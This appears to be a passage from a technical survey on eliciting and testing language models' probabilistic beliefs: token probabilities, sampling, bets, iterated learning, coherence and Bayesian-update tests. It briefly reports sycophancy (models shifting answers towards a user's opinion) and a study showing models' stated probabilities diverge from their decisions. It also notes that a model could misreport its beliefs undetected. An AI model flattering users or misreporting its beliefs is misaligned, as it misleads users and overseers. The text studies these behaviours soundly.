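The same method works for any number of options. *BayesBench* asks each question once per option, moving every answer along one place each time, so that each answer occupies each position once. If an answer's score is its own strength plus a bonus for its position, averaging the scores gives every answer the same bonus, which drops out when the scores become probabilities.

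Averaging the probabilities can give a different answer from averaging the log odds. In the example, the two orders give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.62, whose mean of 0.72 is close enough to the 0.73 that corresponds to the average log odds of 1.0. If the bonus were 3 instead of 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.55, while the log odds would still average 1.0.

The correction also assumes that a position gives the same bonus to every answer. If being option A added 0.5 to heads but 0.9 to tails, the two orders would give 1.5 and 0.1, and the average of 0.8 would be too low. Those two numbers alone would not reveal the error, but repeating the test with different labels, such as 1 and 2, might reveal it.

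### Stated numbers

Asking for a probability in words works with any chatbot. It is the natural method if users will see such numbers, and it takes the least work when a quantity has many possible values, such as a date or a price.

A single reply is a poor measure of the probability a model assigns to an event. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 was asked repeatedly for the probability of the same event, its answers varied most for events with middling probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1. Human judgments show the same pattern. An evaluator should therefore ask several times and report the spread with the average. The model also produces its answer as text, so it may be more likely to give a familiar figure like 0.7 than 0.67.

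### Counting answers

One can ask a model the same question in many fresh chats and count its answers, which requires seeing only the text it produces. For one-word answers, this estimates the token probability but takes more computation than reading it directly, so it is mainly useful when a company hides the probabilities or when the model reasons before answering.

The count depends on the *temperature*, a setting that divides the model's log odds before the software picks a token. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.70 answers "heads" in 70 per cent of chats at temperature 1, in about 84 per cent at temperature 0.5 and in all of them at temperature 0. Even at temperature 1, a hundred chats give a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 0.67 from 0.70.

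Counts are also uninformative if the model always names the likelier side, because a model with a belief of 0.6 in heads would then answer "heads" in 100 out of 100 chats. Telling the model to answer in proportion to its belief does not reliably fix this, since language models are bad at following such instructions. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and the frequencies did not match the request. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested eleven models on a range of standard distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the eleven failed the statistical test for every distribution.

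Models do better when asked for a whole batch of numbers in one reply. In the same tests, the best model's batches passed for 40 per cent of the distributions and the median model's for 7 per cent. But the numbers in a batch depend on one another. *Failure to Mix* also tested batches of ten answers, each meant to be a one with probability 0.45, and one total of ones came up extremely often. If the answers were independent, no total would appear in more than about 24 per cent of batches. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that batches meant to follow a bell curve always started with values from a very small range, so the first number in a batch is not a fair sample either.

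In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) found the same trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that instruction tuning added its own bias. As a remedy, they kept a set of sixteen values and repeatedly had the model replace one after showing it the other fifteen. With the untuned model, this gave a more accurate distribution than separate requests and less dependence between values than a batch.

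### Bets

The last method infers a belief from choices. In one procedure, Choi and colleagues show the model two candidate values and draw a random price between $0 and $100. They ask whether it would pay that price for a bet that returns $100 if a particular candidate is the more plausible one. Anyone who cares only about expected money accepts whenever the price in dollars is below their probability in per cent. For the coin, accepting at $60 and refusing at $70 would put the belief between 0.60 and 0.70. The model only has to answer yes or no, so its token probabilities need not be accurate.

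Llama-3.1-8B seemed to accept or refuse at random, and using a larger model that reasoned in writing only partly fixed this. The inference also needs an assumption about what the model values. A model that avoids risk might refuse at $60 even if its probability is 0.67, and an evaluator couldn't tell from its refusals alone whether it was cautious or doubtful. Bets and decisions are still the best evidence of how a belief will affect what a model does, for example when it works as an agent.

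### What else the model has read

A model's answer depends on all the text in its context, including its own earlier answers. If an evaluator asks for the probability of heads and then of tails in one chat, the model can subtract its first answer from 1. In separate chats it can't see its other answer, so two probabilities that sum to 1 are better evidence of a stable belief.

The way evidence is presented can also affect a model's answer. *BayesBench* presents the same coin flips either in one fresh prompt or one per turn, with the model's replies left in between. An ideal observer would give the same answer both ways, because its own replies contain no new information about the coin. A language model's earlier guesses, however, may influence its answer, or it may fail to use early flips in a long conversation. In the benchmark, answers differed most between the two formats for small models.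 Presenting all the evidence at once better tests whether a model can compute a posterior, while the turn-by-turn format is closer to how people use chatbots.

A reasoning mode can improve a model's answers. Ku and colleagues note that the models that chose well between gambles after reasoning in writing made noisy choices without it and sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. But reasoning also changes what a token probability means. Once the model has written "so heads is more likely", the answer token is almost certain to be "heads". Suppose the reasoning favours heads in 70 runs out of 100 and tails in the rest, and the model gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.99. A single run will then give heads a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, and only the average over many runs will be about 0.70. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the question or ask the model to state a probability.

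### Working back to a prior

These methods give the model's answer to one question. Several answers together can reveal the prior behind them, as the three coin predictions did in the previous section. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 task does this for everyday quantities. If a man's current age is t and the evaluator is equally likely to have met him at any point in his life, then

P(lifespan | t) ∝ P(lifespan) ÷ lifespan, for lifespans of at least t

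and the prediction is the median of this distribution. Under a prior proportional to 1/lifespan, which carries almost no information, the prediction is always twice the current age. Real knowledge shows up as a departure from doubling.

To recover a prior, the researcher chooses a family of curves and finds the one that best reproduces the model's predictions. In studies recounted by Ku and colleagues, GPT-4's answers about lifespans fitted a bell-curve prior with a mean of about 79 years and a standard deviation of about 9.5. That prior implies a predicted lifespan of about 78 for an 18-year-old and 99 for a 96-year-old, whereas doubling their current ages would give 36 and 192.

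The result depends on the chosen family and on the assumption that the model's answers are medians. It may also differ from the prior the model gives when prompted for one. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks for this difference in prediction tasks. It prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to predict with a linear model, fits the coefficients to the predictions, and compares the implied prior with the stated one. The fit will be poor if GPT-3.5-turbo is not using a linear rule.

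### Iterated learning

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses a method that doesn't require a family of curves. The method comes from experiments in which each person learns from the previous person's answers.

1. Ask the model how long a random 20-year-old man will live. Suppose it says 65.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and 65, say 51, and ask about a man of that age. Suppose it says 78.
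3. Draw an age between 1 and 78, and continue for twelve rounds.
4. Run a hundred such chains and plot the final predictions.

If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the plot approximates its prior. When the predicted lifespans already follow the prior, drawing an age for each one produces pairs of lifespan and age that follow the model's joint distribution. Replacing each lifespan with a fresh draw from the posterior for that age preserves this distribution, so the lifespans still follow the prior. Chains that start elsewhere move towards the prior. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and Choi and colleagues' remedy for bad batches is a version of it.

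Zhu and Griffiths ran GPT-4 at temperature 1 and told it to reply with only a single value. For six everyday quantities, including film takings and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common values matched those from earlier experiments on people. Zhu and Griffiths made this comparison by eye because the human data were available only as published plots. GPT-4 estimated the reigns of pharaohs better than people, who overestimate them because they have modern lifespans in mind. The method also gave median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a Mars colony.

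The best test was whether a recovered prior could predict new answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, recovered its prior over causal strengths, and used that prior in a Bayesian model to predict further judgments with different sample sizes. For proteins that turn genes on, the model's typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with a uniform prior. For proteins that turn genes off, the error was 0.27 with the recovered prior and 0.26 with the uniform one. The recovered prior gave the higher correlation in both cases, but its support from these results is weak because the uniform prior did almost as well.

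In the coin experiment, GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips in each round and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. Its answer set the coin's bias for the next round's ten flips. After twelve rounds, the probability of heads was near 0 or 1 in most chains of rounds, as if GPT-4 expected coins to be completely biased. Earlier experiments on people had produced a similar U-shaped distribution.

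Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that this could happen without any prior. Suppose a model reports the sample proportion, so 3 heads in 10 becomes 30 in 100. The next ten flips might contain 2 heads or 5, and the number keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 has a 30 per cent chance of ending at all heads. These changes are fast enough to matter over twelve rounds, because each round reduces the expected value of θ(1−θ), where θ is the coin's bias, by a tenth, and only 28 per cent of it is left after the twelfth.

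Cui and Yu varied the chain's starting point in six models to check whether it recovers a true prior. A true prior should appear wherever the chain starts, whereas the end point of a wandering chain depends on where it started.

- GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the start, almost exactly as simple reporting of proportions predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled on a bell shape around 0.5 from every start, and Llama-3.1-70B on a distribution skewed towards tails.
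- GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at that end. Gemma-2-2B did the reverse.

On lifespans, all six models gave similar distributions from every starting point, which supports that part of Zhu and Griffiths's work. None of the six was the version of GPT-4 they used, so the U shape they found remains unexplained, but it is no longer good evidence about GPT-4's prior.

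A model can pass the check and still yield the wrong prior. Suppose a model has a Beta(20,20) prior and always reports its posterior mean instead of drawing from the posterior. The final values of its chains won't depend on the starting point, but their standard deviation will be about 0.03, whereas the prior's is 0.08, so the recovered prior will be centred correctly but much too narrow. This may be relevant to Zhu and Griffiths's observation that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's.

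An informal replication, *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), found surprising differences between the priors recovered from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. It also asked GPT-4o directly 100 times. Increasing this to 1,200, to match the number of calls in the chains, made no real difference to the result.

### Stated beliefs and medical decisions

A model could state one probability and act on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked for the probability of the condition. In a separate chat, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases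 per task, with five repetitions.

Their main test makes no assumption about how the model values each outcome. It compares patients to whom the model assigned the same probability of illness, such as 0.30. If that probability contains everything the model has inferred about the illness, the patients it then diagnosed should be ill no more often than the rest. If they are ill more often, the model's decisions used information missing from the probability.

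All sixteen combinations of model and task failed. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained a separate program to predict who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error on average.

| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
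| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

A second test asked whether decisions shifted steadily towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose, again without assuming particular values for the outcomes. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations, and the results in six more were compatible with a weaker version of the rule. Llama on the fever cases was the only combination that broke it. The researchers also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek no more than repeating the question did, but it changed Llama's considerably more.

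Yamin and colleagues write that an agent that fails the main test must "know more than they say". At least some of the failures could have a more ordinary explanation. If a model rounds its probabilities, or gives slightly different ones from chat to chat, the stated probability loses detail that the decision may preserve. The decision and the stated probability together will then predict illness better than the probability alone, even if the same belief produced both. With reductions of around 5 per cent, the stated probabilities of the stronger models are usable but incomplete summaries of what drives their decisions. Passing the tests would not prove sincerity either, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could, as the researchers acknowledge, misreport its beliefs and still pass.

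### What to report

Cui and Yu could test Zhu and Griffiths's coin result because they had the prompts and the settings. The version that Zhu and Griffiths published in 2025 also names the exact model, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which matters given how much the recovered priors differed between two versions of GPT-4. Anyone repeating an elicitation experiment needs the following:

- the exact model version, the date, and the full prompts, including any system instructions
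- the temperature, the reasoning setting and any limit on the length of replies
- whether the questions shared a chat, and whether the evidence came at once or turn by turn with the model's replies kept
- for token probabilities, which spellings counted as each answer, how much probability they had before rescaling, and how the evaluator rotated and averaged the options
- for stated numbers and counts, the number of repetitions, the spread, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable replies
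- for bets and decisions, the payoffs and whatever the analysis assumes about the model's preferences
- for recovered priors, the likelihood, the assumed decision rule and any chosen family of curves, and for chains their number, length and starting points

If researchers also publish the model's raw replies, others can try a different decision rule or averaging method without running the model again, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn it.

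## Testing whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

An evaluator who asks a language model how likely a party is to win an election has no reference posterior to compare the answer with. The evaluator can still check whether the model's answers agree with one another, because probabilities must follow certain rules. No probability is negative, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. These three rules are known as Kolmogorov's axioms, and the other rules of probability follow from them.

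If a model's answers are incoherent, at least one must be wrong, so a coherence test can expose errors even on questions whose correct answers nobody knows. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate. Ku and colleagues treat coherence tests as a separate method from comparison with a Bayesian model, because the tests check judgments against rules rather than predicting them.

### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, although the person who takes them considers each one fair. Suppose a model gives one team a 0.6 chance of winning a final and the other team a 0.5 chance, and a bettor uses these probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the named team wins. The bettor would buy both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 0.10 whoever wins. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would sell both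 tickets for 0.90 and have to pay out 1, again losing 0.10.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains that bets guaranteeing a loss exist exactly when a set of probabilities breaks one of the axioms of probability. The test therefore works even for a model that never bets.

Incoherence also reduces accuracy. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) cites a theorem that for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set closer to the truth. For the two teams, 0.55 and 0.45 would be better. The total squared error would be slightly lower either way, falling from 0.410 to 0.405 if the first team wins and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it loses.

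### The pattern in GPT-4's errors

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. For a pair such as "rainy" and "cold", they asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each without the other. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these:

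P(rainy) + P(cold) − P(both) − P(either)

P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(either)

In earlier experiments on people, sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero. Sums with one extra added term were above zero, and sums with two were about twice as far above. The language models' answers followed the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

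A pull towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose a model reports every belief θ as 0.8θ + 0.1. If its beliefs are 0.4 for rain, 0.1 for cold without rain and 0.5 for either, it reports 0.42, 0.18 and 0.50, so the sum with the extra term is 0.10 instead of 0. The pulls cancel in the balanced sum, which is still 0.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation from psychology called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior over the probability. Eight imagined cases and a uniform prior give exactly the formula above. The answers would then be incoherent because the person applies Bayes' rule to each question separately. A rival theory, in which noise corrupts the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern, and the language models' answers could not show which theory is right.

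All four models are long out of date, but the pattern is still a reason to be wary of weak tests. The most obvious test is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The model in the example passes, with 0.42 for rain and 0.58 for no rain, although it has distorted both numbers.

### Separate chats and shared chats

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts of real events. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each of three rules:

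- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one. Each scenario had six thresholds.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80 per cent chance that it would control at least 75 per cent. When the related questions shared a chat, violations fell to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini and to one in thirty for Gemma.

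Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same set of beliefs from one chat to the next. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because the experimenters sampled the answers at temperature 0.7 and counted every deviation, however small. A model that answers 0.50 half the time, 0.45 a quarter of the time and 0.55 a quarter of the time would give different answers to two descriptions of the same event in 62.5 per cent of cases, even if the wording had no effect. But noise of that size can't explain the largest violations. Gemini gave a 35 per cent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 per cent chance that it would not.

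A newer experiment separates noise from lasting disagreement. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the *law of total probability*. If a hidden fact Z has several possible values z, then

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z)

Suppose a model reads a news source's track record and gives a 0.7 chance that the source is careful. It gives a claim from that source a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and a 0.5 chance if it is careless. The overall chance that the claim is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model answers 0.70 when asked directly, the two probabilities differ by 0.42 in log odds.

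Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate chat containing the same records. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is less than two percentage points. It was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37. On the simpler problems that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps grew when the records described the evidence in words like "usually", or when the claim had several linked parts. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made lasting errors on some items that gave every number.

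Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to measure noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Most of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. After correcting for noise, the estimated typical gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the contrast is tentative. Within every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors against the true answer. This is partly automatic, since two routes that disagree can't both be right, but it means a user could find suspect answers without knowing the truth.

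The best models were therefore nearly coherent across separate chats, unlike Filbry and colleagues' models. The newer models are stronger, but the task also differed. Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, whereas a forecast about Taiwan depends on whatever the model retrieves from its training.

The way a model's probabilities are elicited can reverse the direction of the error. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a text and whether it did not. Each text fitted exactly one of three labels. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 0.74 on average when read from the first token, and to 1.05 when the model wrote them as numbers.

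Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what noise would produce. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14. These results are partly consistent with a bias towards 0.5, because its probabilities were 0.05 too high on average for single labels and 0.04 too low for questions about whether either of two labels applied. But its probabilities for "not this label" questions, which describe the same events as the two-label questions, were almost exactly right on average, so the wording matters too.

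Yamin and colleagues, who compared stated beliefs with decisions in medical tasks, point out that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, so an incoherent answer may still be sincere.

### The order of the evidence

Some rules apply to a whole sequence of predictions. A sequence is *exchangeable* if changing the order of its outcomes leaves its probability the same. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Marr made a similar point about arithmetic using a cash register, where the total doesn't depend on the order in which the items go through.

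The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone's predictions for an endless series of coin flips are exchangeable, they match those of a Bayesian with some prior over a fixed bias. An evaluator can therefore test for Bayesian prediction without knowing the prior, by shuffling the evidence and checking whether the model's prediction changes.

The forgetting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted to small models fails this test because its predictions depend on the order of the flips. With a uniform prior and the discount of 0.91 they found for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the rule predicts heads with probability 0.69 after four tails followed by six heads, but 0.49 after six heads followed by four tails. The Bayesian answer is 7/12, or 0.58, in both cases. Averaged over all possible orders, the rule's prediction is 0.59, which is close to the Bayesian answer.

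In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), Chlon and colleagues describe how a model's predictions may be Bayesian when averaged over the orders in which the context could appear, even though its prediction for a particular order is not. A user normally sees the prediction for only one order, so being Bayesian on average doesn't guarantee a good answer. Shuffling the evidence and averaging the results could help, but requires more queries.

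### The expected next prediction

The *martingale property* requires the expected value of the next prediction to equal the current one. After 6 heads and 4 tails, an observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 7/12. One more head would raise this to 8/13, and one more tail would lower it to 7/13. The observer expects a head with probability 7/12, so the expected next prediction is

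7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 91/156 = 7/12

Each flip changes the observer's prediction, but the observer can't know in advance in which direction. An observer who expects to be more confident of heads after the next flip should already be more confident.

An overconfident observer who doubles the correct log odds fails this test. Doubling turns a probability of 7/12 for heads into 0.662. The next prediction will be 0.719 after a head or 0.576 after a tail, and its expected value under the observer's own probabilities is 0.671, not 0.662. The prediction therefore drifts upwards by about 0.01 per flip at first. To find such a drift in a language model, an evaluator has the model continue the same sequence many times with its own predicted flips, then compares the average later prediction with the first.

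In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested consequences of the martingale property on artificial tasks, including sequences of binary outcomes and of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The models violated the property, and Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

This conclusion depends on the model treating the outcomes as exchangeable. Someone who knows that a device alternates between heads and tails can correctly predict heads with certainty now and tails with certainty next time, even though these predictions violate the martingale property. A model's predictions could also drift coherently if it assigns some probability to the coin's bias changing, so the prompt should specify that the bias is fixed.

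Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous list, and read its exact probabilities for the options at each step. On a common-sense question, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five answers from separate chats into the prompt removed most of the drift.

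Kim and colleagues interpret the later answers as coming from a stable belief, though they acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. On a set of common-sense questions, the option that Llama favoured over a long list of answers was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the experimenters asked directly. Accuracy over the long list also reached 78 per cent when the prompt included the five separate answers. The model's answers may have stabilised simply because it was copying those already on the list.

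### The size of an update

The tests so far don't check whether a model changes its mind by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, propose a measure of this, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*. For two hypotheses A and B, they compute two quantities from a model's token probabilities:

expected update = log [P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B)]

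observed update = log [P(A | evidence) ÷ P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

Bayes' rule makes the two equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over many pairs of hypotheses and pieces of evidence.

Suppose a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. A model assigns the sentence "I like stories about marriage and money" 11 times as much probability if the favourite is Austen, so the expected update to its log odds for Austen is log 11, or 2.4. If its prior for Austen was 1/3, its posterior should be 0.85. A model that updates by only 0.8 will give a posterior of 0.53. The table gives invented results for this sentence and three others, with positive numbers favouring Austen.

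| Evidence | Expected update | Timid model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like stories about marriage and money" | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| "I like witty heroines" | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| "I like a good villain" | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| "I like blank verse" | −2.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

Subtracting each column's mean, 0.15 for the expected updates and 0.05 for the timid model's, leaves 2.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −2.25 for the expected updates and 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 for the model's. The products of the pairs add up to 3.75, and the squares add up to 11.25 and 1.25, so the correlation is 3.75 ÷ √(11.25 × 1.25) = 1. The timid model gets a perfect score even though each of its updates is a third of the right size.

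The problem is visible in the slope, which is 3.75 ÷ 11.25 = 1/3. The erratic model has a slope of 1 and a correlation of only 0.86, yet its updates are slightly closer to the right ones, with a typical error of 1.0 compared with 1.1, so an evaluator needs both the correlation and the slope.

Imran and colleagues report both the coefficient and the slope for models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters and no post-training. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and rose with model size. The slopes in their main results ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so every model updated by less than half of what its own likelihoods required. This resembles the conservatism Edwards found in people, but the cause may be different. The slope was lower when the model assigned a low probability to the wording of the evidence, as it did for most of the sentences.

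They prefer a correlation because a measure of error may penalise models for making more confident predictions. They think this may be why Fluri and colleagues (2023), who measured error, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is a reason to report the correlation, but the timid model shows that it can't replace a measure of error. A later section covers the same coefficient applied to beliefs read from inside a network.

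### Evidence and a user's opinion

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) checked models' posteriors over four fixed hypotheses against the models' own priors and likelihoods, as in the earlier lung cancer example. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this method to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user.

Agreeing with a user isn't always sycophantic, because the user may know something relevant. Atwell and colleagues therefore asked for each posterior in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

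Every model moved towards the user's opinion. Compared with no opinion, the log odds shifted by 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These shifts would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.54, 0.60 and 0.76. A third person's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini's log odds by 0.32, so most of its 0.40 shift had little to do with pleasing the user. A third person's opinion had almost no effect on Llama 3.2.

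Atwell and colleagues then measured how far the answers were from the posteriors implied by each model's own probabilities. Suppose the implied posterior is 0.67. If the model first says 0.75 and the user's opinion pushes it to 0.83, the error doubles. If it first says 0.60 and moves to 0.68, the error almost disappears. The data had this pattern. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the typical error by about 0.10 where the model had updated too much and lowered it by about 0.10 where it had updated too little. Over all cases, the error hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall error would have missed the effect.

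The rise in error is expected, because pushing up an answer that is already too high makes it worse. The fall in error is more informative, because a large enough push would have overshot. Atwell and colleagues call this being right for the wrong reason.

However, the reference posterior stays the same when the prompt adds the user's opinion. If that opinion is evidence, Bayes' rule requires the posterior to change according to how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if each hypothesis were true. Comparing the user with a third person avoids this problem when measuring the shift, but the error measure still has it.

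### Passing without learning from the evidence

A model that gives heads a probability of 7/12 after every flip, whatever the outcome, satisfies the martingale property, because its next prediction always equals its current one. Its predictions are also exchangeable. It behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin's bias is 7/12, so it passes any test of its predictions for coherence. To find fault with it, an evaluator has to state a different prior in the prompt or compare the predictions with the real flips. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient doesn't give this model a good score, because the model makes no updates to correlate.

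The forgetting rule also satisfies the martingale property, although it fails the exchangeability test. Let M be the rule's total count of heads and tails and p its current prediction, so that its count of heads is Mp. After one more flip, the total is γM + 1 and the expected count of heads is γMp + p. The expected next prediction is the second divided by the first, which equals p for any γ. The Gemma model's fitted rule therefore passes, even though it mostly predicts a repeat of the last flip. Reporting the sample proportion also passes, because it is the same rule with no forgetting and no prior. A test of the martingale property therefore can't distinguish Bayesian updating from some of the simple strategies that evaluators most need to rule out.

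Extreme likelihoods also make it easy to agree with Bayes' rule. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models gave the probability that the man was the doctor before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. A second study used a pilot and a flight attendant, with the evidence that one of them had spoken to air traffic control.

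The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a later step, where the models harshly judged a person who had used similar statistics about men and women. Vitali and Banaji also conclude that the models update their beliefs much as people do and come close to Bayes' rule. But the models nearly always answered that no nurses perform surgery. In the airline study, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite because the models answered that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control.

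An infinite likelihood ratio makes the posterior 1 whatever the prior was. If 40 per cent of doctors and no nurses have performed surgery, then someone who has performed surgery must be a doctor rather than a nurse, whether the prior probability of being a doctor was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If 2 per cent of nurses had also performed surgery, the likelihood ratio would be 20 and the posteriors would be 0.69, 0.95 and 0.99. Only the second version tests whether a model combines its prior with the evidence, because in the first a model can match Bayes' rule just by knowing that surgeons are doctors.

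The models didn't always do even that. In the hospital study, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 1 when it gave its likelihoods before the other numbers. When it gave the likelihoods last, its median posterior was 0.95, lower than those likelihoods implied. People had accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so the same questions were a harder test of whether their probabilities agreed.

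To avoid this problem, Potash chose questions for which the correct answers and the probabilities of the hidden facts all lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and each hidden fact changed the probability of the answer by at least 0.10. Applying a similar rule to the models' own stated probabilities would have excluded nearly every trial in the hospital and airline studies.

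## Measuring the distance from the exact posterior

An evaluator who knows the exact posterior can measure how far a model's answer is from it, as well as check whether the model is coherent. Researchers use several measures of this distance, and the choice of measure can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose a machine has one, two or three faulty parts, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 given the evidence. A language model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. A test that checked only which answer the model rated most probable would give it a perfect score.

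The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.2 + 0.12 + 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0.20. It is also the model's largest error on any yes-or-no question about the number of faulty parts. The model makes that error on whether exactly one part is faulty, where it gives a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares ratios of probabilities. It has two directions. If p is the reference posterior and q is the model's answer,

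forward KL = sum of p × log(p ÷ q)

reverse KL = sum of q × log(q ÷ p)

With natural logarithms, the forward KL of the model's answer is −0.176 + 0.183 + 0.161, or about 0.17 nats, and the reverse KL is about 0.12 nats. Since e^0.17 is about 1.18, the forward KL means that the ideal observer gives the truth about 1.18 times as much probability as the model does, on a geometric average.

The *error of the mean* compares only the expected values. The expected number of faulty parts is 1.4 for the reference and 1.12 for the model, so the error is 0.28.

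The table applies these measures to four answers, all of which make one faulty part the most probable.

| Model's answer | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.16 | 0.30 |
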